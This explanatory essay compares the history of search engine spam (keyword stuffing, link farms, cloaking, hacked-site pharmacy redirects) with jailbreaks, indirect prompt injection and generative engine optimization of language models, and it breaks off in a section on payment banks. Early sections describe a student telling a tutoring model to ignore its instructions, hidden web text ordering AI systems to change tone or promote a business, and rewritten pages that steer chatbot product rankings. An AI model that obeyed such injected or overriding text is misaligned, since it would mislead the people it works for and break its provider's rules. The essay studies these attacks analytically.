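# What the history of search engine spam predicts about jailbreaks and prompt manipulation

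## What are search spam, jailbreaks and prompt manipulation?

Search spam is content or links that someone creates to make a page rank higher in a search engine than its value to readers would justify. The practice dates from the mid-1990s, and search companies and spammers have been adapting to each other's methods ever since. Computer scientists call the study of this contest adversarial information retrieval. Language models have brought two related problems. Outsiders write text to steer what a model tells other people, and users look for ways to get a model to break its provider's rules. Prompt manipulation is the general term for both, where a prompt is all the text that a model reads before it answers.

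### How a search engine ranks pages, and where spam begins

Google divides the work of its search engine into crawling, indexing and serving. In crawling, a program called Googlebot downloads pages. The web has no central register, so Googlebot finds new pages by following links from known pages or by reading lists that site owners submit. In indexing, software analyses the text and images, groups near-identical pages, picks one page to represent each group and stores the result in a database. Many pages never reach the database. In serving, the software finds pages that match a user's query and orders them by hundreds of factors. These can include the searcher's location, language and device, so a search for bicycle repair shops brings up different results in Paris and Hong Kong.

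Google sells advertisements but doesn't accept payment for a higher rank, so a site owner who wants one has to change something the ranking software measures, either on the page or in the links to it. This is called search engine optimization (SEO). Much of it is harmless or even useful, such as making pages load quickly, writing clear headings, and providing text that a crawler can read.

Google's spam policies define spam as techniques meant to deceive users or manipulate search rankings. Cloaking means showing a search engine different content from what people see, such as a page about travel destinations for the search engine and a page about discount drugs for people. Keyword stuffing means filling a page with search terms until it reads unnaturally. Link spam means creating links mainly to raise a site's rank. Spammers often leave these links in user-generated content, meaning pages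 that the public can write on, such as forum threads, wikis and self-publishing platforms.

Whether a technique counts as spam depends on its purpose, which is hard to infer from a page. White text on a white background breaks the rules, but a menu that hides text until the visitor clicks on it does not. Buying a link is allowed if the buyer and seller tag it so that it passes no ranking credit, and is spam otherwise. Google uses automated detection and, where needed, human reviewers, and it ranks offenders lower or removes them from the results.

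### How a language model gets its instructions

A chatbot's model receives a conversation as a list of labelled messages. In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, each label carries a level of authority. OpenAI's fixed rules have the most authority, and nobody can override them from inside a conversation. Next come system messages from OpenAI, then messages from the developer (a company that builds an application on the model), then messages from the user. If the developer of a recipe app restricts the model to cooking and a user asks for sports news, the model should steer back to cooking. Web pages, attached files and quoted text have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instruction inside them as information, not as an order. OpenAI keeps revising the document, and its *Model Release Notes*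 record an update in August 2026.

These rules describe how the model should behave, but nothing in how it works guarantees that it will. The model processes the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of a web page as one long sequence, and only labels and training keep them apart. OpenAI warns that if a developer pastes in outside text without marking it off, it can be extremely difficult for the model to distinguish that text from the developer's own instructions.

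Models also learn to refuse. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. If the judges consistently prefer a refusal when someone asks how to build a bomb, the model becomes very likely to refuse such requests. But the judgments vary and contain errors, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* points out. More fundamentally, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that no training process can cover every situation, and that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Training therefore produces a strong tendency to refuse, but nobody has mapped the situations where it fails.

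Providers don't rely on training alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that if one fails, the others may still prevent harm. A typical extra layer is a filter that checks what goes into the model or comes out of it. Filters also wrongly flag some harmless items, and the share of harmless items they flag is called the false positive rate. These outer layers protect a model only when the provider runs it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without filters and alter its parameters, including those that produce refusals.

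To use the web, a model writes a message addressed to a tool, such as a browser. A program then fetches the page and adds its text to the conversation, and the model runs again with the page as part of its input. A generative engine is a system that does this for search, retrieving web pages and having a language model write one answer from them. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps: one model breaks the question into simpler queries, a search engine returns sources for each, and a model writes a single answer with citations. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds leads its software to run further searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. Google's AI answers draw on its ordinary search index and ranking systems. Anyone who wants to influence such an answer therefore has to get a page retrieved before its wording can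 matter, and traditional SEO still helps with that.

### Jailbreaks, injections and optimization for AI answers

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce something its provider has trained or configured it to refuse. "Provider" here includes a company that offers a service built on somebody else's model. In a harmless example, a developer tells a model that tutors ninth-graders in maths to give hints and never the full solution. If a student tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, and it complies, the student has jailbroken it. In OpenAI's version of this example, the correct response is to keep giving hints.

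In an indirect prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a page, email or file that a model reads while working for someone else. Google's security researchers searched an archive of the public web for such text and found many pranks, including a page with an invisible instruction for AI systems to change their tone of voice. The person who asked for a summary of that page neither wrote nor saw the instruction. Terminology is unsettled. The US standards institute NIST distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection, and Google's researchers treat jailbreaking by a user as a form of the direct kind.

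Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing and placing content so that generative engines cite it or repeat its claims. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term and illustrated it with a pizza restaurant whose website the engine overlooks. After the owner rewrites the site, the restaurant appears in the answer. Rank is a poor measure of success here because a generative engine gives one text instead of a list. Aggarwal and colleagues used other measures, such as the share of the answer's words that are in sentences citing the page, with extra weight for sentences near the top.

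*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much wording alone affects the way chatbots rank products. The researchers invented 80 brands and published six versions of a product for each, with identical specifications and nearly identical prices but different descriptions and reviews. They then gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the addresses of the six pages and asked for a ranking. If wording made no difference, each version would come first about one time in six. The versions rewritten with the most successful method, which revises a text repeatedly in response to the rankings it gets, came first for 66 to 76 percent of the brands. That's a large effect, though the chatbots didn't have to find the pages themselves, and the method had already used some of ChatGPT's rankings as feedback. But a Claude model that received the same texts directly ranked those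 versions last on average.

The result sits awkwardly with the advice that Google gives site owners. Google (2026) announced a guide to its AI search features in May, and in it Google tells them that they needn't write in any special way for AI systems. (The guide is about Google Search, whereas Kong and colleagues tested the Gemini chatbot with the pages already in hand, so both may be right.)

GEO isn't inherently manipulative, any more than SEO is. A restaurant that publishes its opening hours in a machine-readable format deceives nobody. But optimization can turn into deception fairly easily. One of the original GEO methods replaces vague descriptions with statistics wherever possible, which sounds like good writing advice. Kong and colleagues ran an automatic check for numbers that were contradicted or unsupported by a product's specifications, and it flagged all 80 descriptions produced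 by that method.

Paid GEO can also deceive by hiding who is speaking. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed one such operation across three Chinese content platforms. A client pays a vendor, which publishes promotional articles through accounts it controls that pose as news outlets or experts. AI assistants retrieve these articles and cite them when a shopper asks which brand is best. Such articles are placements, meaning articles published for a paying client so that search engines or generative engines will find them. The network mostly promoted ordinary consumer goods. The shopper may get a decent product, but has no way of knowing that the recommendation began as an advertisement.

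The same page can contain both deceptive GEO, which gives the model claims to weigh, and an injection, which gives it a command to follow. Some of the injections that Google's researchers found were commands to recommend the site owner's business over others, a cruder way of pursuing GEO's goal. Google's rules barely distinguish between the two. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), the company clarified on May 15, 2026, that its existing spam policies also apply to AI-written answers in Search.

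| | Who acts | System manipulated | Who is harmed | What the manipulator gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search spam | A site owner, or someone the owner pays | The search engine's ranking | Searchers and honest competitors | Visitors, and the sales or advertising income they bring |
| Jailbreak | The user | The model's refusals and its provider's other safeguards | The provider, and third parties if the user does damage with the output | An answer or service that the provider withholds |
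| Indirect prompt injection | Anyone who can write on a page, email or file that the model will read | A model at work for someone else | The person the model is working for | Promotion, stolen data, sometimes only amusement |
| Deceptive GEO | A company, or a vendor it pays | A generative engine's choice of sources and the answer it writes | People who rely on the answer, and honest competitors | Recommendations, and the sales that follow |

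In a jailbreak, the user manipulates the system. In search spam, indirect prompt injection and deceptive GEO, an outsider does, and usually misleads the person who typed the question. That person would welcome a better defence, but a jailbreaking user would not. This is one reason to expect the history of search spam to predict jailbreaks less well than it predicts indirect prompt injection and deceptive GEO.

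### When manipulation pays

Google's security researchers observe that attackers tend to weigh costs against benefits. For manipulators who are in it for money, the sum is short:

profit = revenue per day × lifetime in days − cost

The lifetime of a technique runs from its first use until countermeasures make it useless. In a hypothetical example, a spammer spends 200 dollars on a trick that brings in 20 dollars a day. The spammer breaks even after 10 days, which is the cost divided by the daily revenue. If the trick works for 30 days, it brings in 600 dollars, for a profit of 400. If the search engine blocks the trick after 9 days, it brings in only 180 dollars, for a loss of 20.

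A defender could have inflicted the same 20-dollar loss without catching the trick any sooner. One way is to rank the spammer's page so low that it earns 6 dollars a day instead of 20, even if it stays up for the full 30 days. Another is to raise the spammer's cost from 200 dollars to 620, perhaps by making new accounts hard to get or by imposing a fine. A defence can reduce revenue, lifetime or profit margin by raising costs, and it needn't do any of these perfectly. But it works only if the manipulator cares about profit. Most of the injections that Google's researchers found seemed to come from individual site owners who were trying things out or playing pranks, and so had no revenue to cut.

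Scale makes it harder for the defender to prevent a profit, because part of the cost usually comes only once. Suppose, in the same invented example, that 150 of the 200 dollars went on working out the trick and 50 on publishing a page that uses it. Ten such pages would cost 650 dollars and, at 20 dollars a day each, bring in 1,800 dollars over 9 days. The spammer would make a profit of 1,150 dollars, whereas a single page would lose 20 dollars over the same period. To prevent any profit from the ten pages, the search engine would have to catch the trick within about three days.

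## How did search engines and spammers answer each other?

The earliest search spam was easy to make because search engines of the mid-1990s judged a page mostly by its own text, and the page's owner could write anything there. Since then, search engines have kept moving to signals that site owners find harder to control, and spammers have targeted each new one.

### Words that only the engine read

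*Web Spam Taxonomy*, by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, gives a simple version of TFIDF, the measure behind text ranking. It multiplies a word's frequency on the page by its rarity across the engine's documents. Suppose "apple" makes up 6 of the 30 words on a page and occurs in 4 of the engine's 40 documents. The page scores 6/30 × 40/4 = 2 for that word. A spammer can't make the word rarer elsewhere, but can replace nine other words on the page with "apple", which raises the score to 15/30 × 40/4 = 5.

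Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, computer scientists at Stanford, worked with experts at a major search company and divided spam into boosting techniques, which raise a page's score, and hiding techniques, which keep people from noticing. Spammers can boost a page for one query by repeating a word, or for many queries by adding a whole dictionary to the page. The dictionary method works best for rare words, where few other pages compete. To get past filters that catch plain repetition, spammers scattered their terms through copied news articles or joined sentences from several sources.

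Pages like that are unpleasant to read, so spammers hid the extra words by giving them the colour of the background, and hid links behind transparent images one pixel wide. They didn't need to hide words they put in the keywords meta tag, a field in a page's code where the owner can list the page's topics, because browsers don't display it. ClickZ's *Death of a Meta Tag* (2002) reports that Infoseek and AltaVista began reading the tag in early 1996, and that four of the seven major engines did by mid-1997. Site owners filled it with misleading or repeated words. Lycos dropped the tag in 1998 and AltaVista in July 2002, because spam had made it an unreliable guide to what a page contained. Yahoo kept using it until 2009, according to Search Engine Watch (2009). Google (2009) gave the same reason as AltaVista for ignoring the tag, though according to ClickZ, Google had never used it.

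Stuffing the tag therefore worked, at least a little, for six years on AltaVista and for longer on Yahoo. No engine found a way to tell honest tags from dishonest ones. The engines stopped using the tag instead, so honest site owners lost a way to describe their pages. The engines could do without it because they had found better evidence in the links between pages.

### How a link farm works

A link looks like a recommendation from somebody else, which a site owner can't just type into a page. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, built their ranking on this idea and with two colleagues described the method, PageRank, in 1998. A page is important if important pages link to it. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, write the score r of a page p as

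r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N

The sum runs over every page q that links to p, and ω(q) is the number of links on q, so each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. N is the number of pages on the web. The decay factor α is usually 0.85. The last term adds a small score to every page, regardless of which pages link to it.

An invented web has four pages: a university, an honest pharmacy, a spam pharmacy and a spare page that the spammer owns. The only link goes from the university to the honest pharmacy. The university, the spam pharmacy and the spare page each score only the allowance, which is 0.15/4 = 0.0375. The honest pharmacy ranks first because it gets the allowance plus 85 percent of the university's score, or 0.0375 + 0.85 × 0.0375 = 0.069.

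Now the spammer makes a very small link farm by linking the spare page and the spam pharmacy to each other. Each page passes 85 percent of its score to the other, which passes 85 percent of that back, and so on. Both end up with 0.0375 × (1 + 0.85 + 0.85² + …) = 0.0375/0.15 = 0.25. Relative to the honest pharmacy's score, the spam pharmacy's has risen from about half to more than three and a half times, though nobody outside the farm has linked to it.

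The return link is there because score that reaches a page without outgoing links goes no further, as happens at the honest pharmacy. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina explain that in the best farms, every other page links to the target, the target links back to all of them, and no link leads outside. Bigger farms also work better under PageRank, since every added page brings its own allowance. Such farms had been too expensive for most spammers, but by the time of the taxonomy, domain names and web hosting had become so cheap that the farms were very common.

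### Trust that starts from checked pages

PageRank's weak point is that it gives the allowance to good and bad pages alike. In TrustRank, Gyöngyi and colleagues kept the formula but gave the allowance only to seed pages that a person had checked. They relied on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones, so trust that starts from good pages should mostly stay among them. Trust also fades with distance, because each page passes on only 85 percent of its score, divided among the pages it links to.

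If the university is the only seed, it receives the whole allowance of 0.15. The honest pharmacy gets 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.128. The spam pharmacy and the spare page link to each other, but neither has any score to pass on, so both score zero.

Then the spammer posts a comment on the university's page with a link to the spam pharmacy. The university's page now splits its trust between two links, so each pharmacy receives 0.064. The honest pharmacy's score stays at 0.064, but the spam pharmacy's share circulates through the farm, which multiplies it by 1/(1 − 0.85²), or about 3.6, to give 0.230.

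| Page | PageRank before the farm | PageRank with the farm | TrustRank with the farm | TrustRank with the farm and one comment link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University (seed) | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Honest pharmacy | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.128 | 0.064 |
| Spam pharmacy | 0.038 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.230 |
| Spare page | 0.038 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.195 |

The four-page example exaggerates the damage, since one comment on a real site with hundreds of links would capture only a small share of the trust. But the multiplier of 3.6 is the same however many pages the farm has. Adding farm pages doesn't help under TrustRank, because they bring no allowance, so a spammer does better to spend money on getting links from pages that the engine already trusts.

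Gyöngyi and colleagues tried the method on the roughly 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. To find seeds, they looked for sites from which one can reach many others by following links. Many of the top candidates were spam because spammers had copied whole web directories, so the researchers kept only sites that appeared in a major directory. They examined 1,250 of these by hand and accepted 178 as seeds. For the test, they sorted all sites by PageRank into 20 groups with equal shares of the total score and drew 50 sites from each. They could classify 748 of these 1,000 sites, of which 135 were spam.

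Under PageRank almost 20 percent of the sites in the second-highest group were spam, and about half in the ninth and tenth. Under TrustRank the top five groups contained virtually none. Spam sites from PageRank's second group dropped seven groups on average, while good sites mostly stayed where they were. Lower down TrustRank did worse, with 31 percent spam in its eleventh group. It also had nothing to go on for the 13 million sites, more than a third of the total, that no other site linked to. (Gyöngyi did the classifying personally after watching professionals at work, so some bias is possible.)

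The sample deliberately favoured prominent sites, so 135 out of 748 is a poor estimate of spam on the whole web. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina cite two smaller checks of individual pages, from 2002 and 2003, that found 6.9 and 8.1 percent spam. They put the true share at 10 to 15 percent. Without good measurements over time, nobody could say whether the engines were gaining or losing.

By then the subject had a research community, which held its first workshop, AIRWeb, in 2005. Besides the taxonomy, its programme included work on cloaking, on how much PageRank pages gain by colluding, and on SpamRank, an automatic detector of link spam. A year later, *Topical TrustRank*, an extension of TrustRank, still started from the fact that no single technique could detect every kind of spam.

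### Two versions of the same page

Search engines that rank pages by text or links assume that visitors see the same page as the engine. Spammers break that assumption by cloaking, which means serving the engine's crawler a different page. To do this, the spammer's server must recognise the crawler, either by its network address, which spammers collect in lists, or by the name it sends when it requests a page.

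Doorway pages get a similar result with less effort. The spammer builds many pages, each for a slightly different query, that all redirect visitors to the same destination. In the simplest version, an instruction in the page's code redirects the browser immediately. Search engines could detect this by reading the code, so spammers moved the redirect into scripts, which crawlers of the time didn't run.

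An engine can check for cloaking by having its crawler also request the page as an ordinary browser and comparing the two copies, but a difference doesn't prove deceit. Some sites sent crawlers a version without menus and advertisements, which was easier to index and which some engines may have welcomed. *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web*, from 2006, therefore concentrates on differences in meaning, and notes that few publications had dealt with cloaking. Cloaking is useful only for hiding some other trick from visitors and human reviewers, so it stays useful as long as spammers have a trick worth hiding.

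### Content farms, Panda and Penguin

A content farm publishes huge numbers of cheap articles on whatever people are searching for. It hides nothing, and its text is on topic and sometimes even original. Search engines had treated a page as probably useful if it matched the query and was on a site with decent links, and content farms met that standard as cheaply as possible.

Google responded by estimating the quality of sites. In February 2011 it released an update, later known as Panda, that noticeably changed the results for 11.8 percent of queries. *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) described the update as a demotion for sites that add little value or copy from others. When Panda reached other languages that August, *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) reported that it affected 6 to 9 percent of queries in most of them. These are large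 shares of queries, but they don't show whether the results improved.

Penguin followed in April 2012 and demoted sites that used link schemes or stuffed pages with keywords. Until then, the usual risk in buying links was that they would do nothing, but now they could lower the buyer's own site in the rankings.

Neither update eliminated its target. More than a decade later, researchers classified 16 percent of the sites that appeared most often in Google's product-review results as review farms, which mass-produce shallow product lists.

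### A year of product searches

That figure comes from *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), in which Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues examined whether search engines were losing to spammers. They wrote 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" and "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They collected results once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from late October 2022 to September 2023, a period in which Google made eleven substantial updates. For comparison, they ran the queries on ChatNoir, a research engine that ranks 200 million popular pages by text alone.

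Many review sites make money from affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader buys something. These links are legal, and many good sites use them, but they give publishers a reason to care more about their rank than about their reviews. Pages with affiliate links made up 29 percent of Google's results, 42 percent of Bing's and 41 percent of DuckDuckGo's, compared with 18 percent of ChatNoir's and 2.35 percent of a large sample of the web. On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links and more repetitive wording. ChatNoir's share was lower partly because it found fewer reviews of any kind.

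Bevendorff and colleagues considered whether spam would grow, shrink, or come and go as search engines and spammers took turns gaining the advantage, and found that the third outcome fitted best. Outright spam sites usually disappeared quickly, often right after a Google update or within the two weeks that an update takes to roll out. The updates of August and September 2022 removed several completely. In Google's results, the number of affiliate links on the most heavily monetised pages fell sharply after September 2022 and dipped again with updates in February and April 2023. Affiliate pages slowly recovered between updates.

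Bevendorff and colleagues call the updates' effect "mostly short-lived" but give no figure in days. The February and April updates were seven weeks apart, and the next one they marked came five months later. If affiliate pages were recovering within those gaps, an update held them back for weeks or months.

But Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the beginning. At Bing, the 95th percentile of affiliate links per page fell by almost 70 percent between February and August 2023, though from a very high level. Bevendorff and colleagues couldn't tell whether Bing had cracked down or Google's updates had made the pages not worth maintaining. The vocabulary of the results also became steadily more repetitive on all the engines during the year, so less spam may not have meant better reviews.

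They also noticed that magazines seemed to be the most common newcomers among the top sites, which suggests that adding a cheap review section to a well-known magazine had become a good business.

### Bought names and rented space

In March 2024 Google added three spam policies, and two of them cover the misuse of reputations that somebody else built. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) describes expired domain abuse as buying a lapsed web address to profit from its past. For example, a buyer might put casino pages on a former medical site that old links from other sites still point to. Site reputation abuse means publishing a third party's pages on a respected site, with little oversight, so that they rank higher because of the host's reputation. This works because Google generally assumes a new page is about as good as the rest of its site.

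The remaining policy covers scaled content abuse, the production of many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. Google already had a rule against automatically generated text. The new rule applies whether software, people or both wrote the pages, since that had become hard to tell, and depends on whether the pages are of any use to readers. *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) reports that, by Google's own evaluation, these changes and earlier efforts together cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45 percent, compared with the 40 percent it had predicted. The reduction is impressive if it holds up, but Google chose both the definition of such content and the way to measure it, and Bevendorff and colleagues' measurements stop six months before the update.

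The public record for 2025 and 2026 is mostly about rented space on publishers' sites. Google started penalising sites for it in the United States in May 2024, and by January 2025 publishers in Italy, Spain and elsewhere in Europe were receiving penalties, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025) reported. Publishers complained to the European Commission, which found, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, that Google was demoting news media whose sites included content from commercial partners. The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* describes Google's decision to stop the demotions as an attempt to settle an investigation that could have ended in a fine.

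Since August 30, 2026, under Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), these penalties no longer affect what people in the European Economic Area see. Google may instead treat the rented section as a separate site, which over time ranks on its own merits. This seems like a neater remedy than a penalty because it removes only the borrowed advantage. But Google acknowledges that a separated section doesn't lose the host's ranking signals immediately, and a tenant who pays by the month may not need them for long.

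### Is it a stalemate?

Spam techniques last far longer than the sites that use them. Bevendorff and colleagues describe spam flowing in and out, which suggests a contest in which neither side makes lasting progress. This is true of individual sites, since most of the spam sites they identified were defunct by the final round of data collection. But Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina described the purchase of expired domains two decades ago, and Google gave the practice its own policy only in 2024. Google's current policies still prohibit keyword stuffing, hidden text, cloaking and doorway pages, all of which were already familiar at the time of the first AIRWeb workshop.

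Those policies don't cover stuffing the keywords tag, presumably because there's nothing left to prohibit. The engines stopped rewarding it, and this is their clearest permanent victory in the record. TrustRank similarly stops rewarding the size of a link farm. Both changes also hurt honest people, since legitimate users of the tag lost it and a good new site without links gets no trust.

The engines have also changed what a spammer has to do. In 1997 a spammer needed only a text editor, but one who wants to rent a page on a newspaper's site today needs the newspaper's cooperation. The publisher can refuse, charge more or lose its own search ranking over the deal. Such changes have raised spammers' costs, though not steadily. Cheap domains made link farms affordable, and text generators later did the same for articles, even though the engines had made no mistake in either case.

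Differences between search engines are further evidence against a pure stalemate. Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo searched the same web in the same months, yet spam sites made up 9 percent of the most frequent sites in Google's results, 23 percent in Bing's and 31 percent in DuckDuckGo's. Spammers presumably target Google first because it has the most users, so a lack of attacks is unlikely to explain its lower share. A defender's effort seems to affect how much spam gets through on average, even if spam keeps returning after every update.

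The remaining cases are harder to classify as spam. In 2004 Gyöngyi and colleagues wrote that most people would recognise blatant cases, such as invisible text unrelated to the page. In the 2024 study, the two lead authors independently sorted the most common review sites into categories and agreed only about three quarters of the time. Seven of their disagreements were over whether a site was a magazine or a review farm, and five were over whether it was a review farm or plain spam. A search engine that demotes such sites will sometimes demote real publishers, who could take legal action.

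## Who profited from search spam, and what cut the profits?

In the early 2010s a lot of search spam sold pills and fake handbags, because the shops behind it couldn't easily buy ordinary advertising. *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014) reports that Google paid 500 million dollars to settle a US government case over advertisements from unlicensed pharmacies, and that it now has safeguards to keep them out. That left these pharmacies with the unpaid results. Researchers posed as customers of the shops and traced the payments, so the trade's prices, suppliers and banks are on record.

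### From a search to a sale

In 2011, a search for the impotence drug Cialis brought up the address of a computer science laboratory at the University of Massachusetts. Clicking the result led to a shop selling a generic version for $3.30 a pill, the public radio station WYSO (2011) reported. Four of the top six results had university addresses.

In the same year, Leontiadis, Moore and Christin explained how such results work in *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade*. An attacker breaks into a well-ranked website, often through outdated blogging software, and installs cloaking code. The code shows the crawler the site's own text plus links to pages that the attacker wants to promote, and it sends people who arrive from a search for drugs to a pharmacy. It could recognize these people because browsers passed on the address of the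 previous page, and the address of a results page contained the query. Everyone else sees the normal site, including its owner, who therefore has little reason to suspect anything. Many of the diverted visitors pass through a redirector, or traffic broker, which is a site that collects visitors from hacked sites and forwards them to shops.

Few people ran this whole chain themselves. *Click Trajectories* (2011), by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, is a study of email spam, but it points out that search spam used the same business model. Spammers mostly worked as independent affiliates, for a commission of typically 30 to 50 percent of the sale. The affiliate programme supplied the rest, including shop templates and visitor statistics, and hired the payment firms and suppliers. The researchers followed one email advertising Viagra through the entire chain. Its link led to a domain from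 a Russian registrar, with a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page came from a computer in Turkey, the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later a package arrived from Chennai, India.

Savage (2013), who worked on several of these studies, explains the division of labour as a way to spread risk and lower costs. It favoured a small group of affiliates, with about 10 percent of them bringing in about 80 percent of a programme's revenue. For the programmes themselves, Savage puts direct costs at 70.8 percent of revenue, indirect costs at 12.8 percent and profit at 16.3 percent, so a rise in costs of about a fifth would have eliminated the profit.

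Sellers of fake luxury goods seem to have organised themselves differently. In *Search + Seizure*, Wang, Der and colleagues (2014) found that each shop dealt directly with payment firms, and they suspect that the groups running the search spam hired their own suppliers. The margins look generous, since a copy of a 2,400-dollar handbag sold for about 250 dollars and could cost as little as 20 dollars to make. One supplier delivered more than 250,000 orders in nine months.

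### How many searchers became buyers?

For the 2011 study, Leontiadis and colleagues ran 218 drug-related queries on Google every day for about nine months between April 2010 and February 2011, using software to follow the top 64 results for each. They found more than 7,000 hacked sites that sent visitors to a few hundred pharmacies. In the first six months, 32 percent of the distinct addresses in the results redirected to a pharmacy. Only 12 of 137,354 addresses belonged to legitimate pharmacies.

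Because search engines ranked sites by reputation, a university's neglected web server was worth breaking into. The median hacked site kept redirecting for 47 days, while university sites lasted 113 days. University sites made up only 6 percent of the hacked sites but had 35 percent of the total impact, which measures how often and how high a site appears in search results. Sites with a PageRank of 7 or more on Google's public scale lasted 153 days, compared with 17 days for sites that scored zero.

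To estimate sales, the researchers first worked out that searches brought about 20 million visits a month to the hacked sites. They then filled shopping baskets at 150 pharmacies and found that 94 of them used one of just 21 payment sites. Those sites received about 855,000 visits a month, and roughly three quarters of the sites linking to them were pharmacies. This gives

share of visitors who buy ≈ 0.75 × 855,000 / 20,000,000 ≈ 3.2%

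If only one in ten visitors to a payment site paid, the share would be about 0.3 percent, or some 64,000 purchases a month. By comparison, an earlier study attributed about 2,100 sales a month to the Storm botnet, a network of infected computers that sent at least a fifth of all email spam at its peak. Leontiadis and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound, which seems too confident because some customers may have come from email spam or from searches outside the sample, inflating the result. Still, the gap between search and email is so large that search was probably the better sales channel.

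### Pressure on the search results

The follow-up study ran the same queries until September 2013, though from late 2011 Google's limits on automated searches meant the researchers could run only some of them each day. The share of results that redirected users rose from around 30 percent in late 2010 to nearly 60 percent in late 2012. Demand for illegal pills is little excuse for Google, because only 26 of the 218 queries were clearly searches for them, and redirects were also the largest category of results for harmless queries, such as those about side effects.

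Google's Panda update of February 2011 cut the share of redirecting results by 2.3 percentage points, but the share began to climb steeply in May and by June was 15.5 points higher than in April. Between October 2011 and March 2012, Google gradually removed the search query from the address that browsers passed on to sites. The attackers' redirection code had relied on the query, yet the share of redirecting results was 9.9 points higher after the change than before it. Google had announced the change well ahead so that honest site owners could prepare, which gave attackers the same notice.

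Firefox, Safari and Chrome switched to encrypted search by default between July 2012 and January 2013, and redirects fell by roughly 20 points during 2013. Leontiadis and colleagues don't claim that the browsers caused the fall. Direct links to unlicensed pharmacies also became more common as redirects became rarer, which offset part of the gain.

Site owners and search engines also got faster at dealing with hacked sites, and the median time before a site stopped redirecting or dropped out of the results fell from about 30 days to about 15. But attackers hacked more sites, and the number per 100 search results rose from about one to nearly four. Halving the lifetime of a hacked site does little to reduce profits if attackers can easily replace it. Traffic brokers were scarcer than hacked sites and lasted longer, with a median of 86 days, and only seven hosting networks supported more than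 ten brokers a day. When one American network apparently shut its brokers down, some of them moved to a Dutch one.

Wang and colleagues measured the damage more directly by estimating shops' orders. From November 2013 to July 2014 they searched Google daily for 100 terms in each of 16 categories, most of them single brands, and found 2.7 million spam results leading to 7,484 shops. They traced more than half of these results to 52 campaigns, each apparently run by one group. They also placed test orders and compared the order numbers. If one test order is numbered 1,000 and another a week later is numbered 1,070, customers have started about 70 orders in between. This method overstates sales, because the shops assigned a number before the customer paid, but it shows whether business is rising or falling.

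One campaign, which the researchers called KEY, used 1,980 doorway sites. In mid-December 2013 most of its results dropped out of Google's top 100, and Google labelled half of the rest as possibly hacked. Orders slowed and the shops stopped processing purchases, though the researchers couldn't rule out that the operators had quit for unrelated reasons. Another campaign almost vanished from the top ten for most of March 2014, but it still had hundreds of lower-ranked results and its orders held steady. Demoting results from the first page to the third may therefore not be enough to reduce orders.

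Google's warning labels achieved much less. They appeared on only 2.5 percent of the spam results, usually on a site's home page rather than on the hacked pages deeper inside, and typically 13 to 32 days after the site started redirecting. In *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker had already found that one search-spam botnet was small and stable, which suggested to them that its operators faced little pressure.

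### Shops that reopened within days

Brand owners can't change search results, but they can ask a court for control of a shop's web address. Two firms that act for them seized almost 40,000 addresses in about two years, but Wang and colleagues saw only 290 seizures among the 7,484 shops they studied, or 3.9 percent. The seized shops had been in the search results for about seven to ten weeks on average. Brand owners usually waited months between rounds of seizures, presumably to spread the legal costs. A new address costs a few dollars, and the legal process to seize it can cost 50 to 100 times as much.

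Seizing a shop's address left the hacked sites and their search rankings untouched, so the campaign only had to point them at a new shop. When a brand owner seized the address of a fake Abercrombie shop in February 2014, its orders dropped at once, but within 24 hours the campaign was sending visitors to a replacement. Campaigns replaced 187 of the 290 seized shops, on average within 7 days for one firm's seizures and 15 days for the other's. Brand owners later seized 81 of the replacements.

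One fake Chanel shop moved to a new web address before anybody seized the old one. It had 93,509 visits in July and August 2014 and about one order for every 151 visits, or roughly ten orders a day. If each order earned 230 dollars, the difference between the price and production cost of the handbag described above, the shop would have made 2,300 dollars a day before shipping and marketing. Even if nine out of ten customers never paid, it would have earned enough in a day to buy dozens of new addresses.

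### Three banks

Levchenko and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. Between August and October 2010, they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam and identified 45 affiliate programmes selling drugs, replicas and software. They attempted 120 purchases, of which banks authorised 76 and settled 56. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95 percent of the goods, weighted by the amount of spam for each programme.

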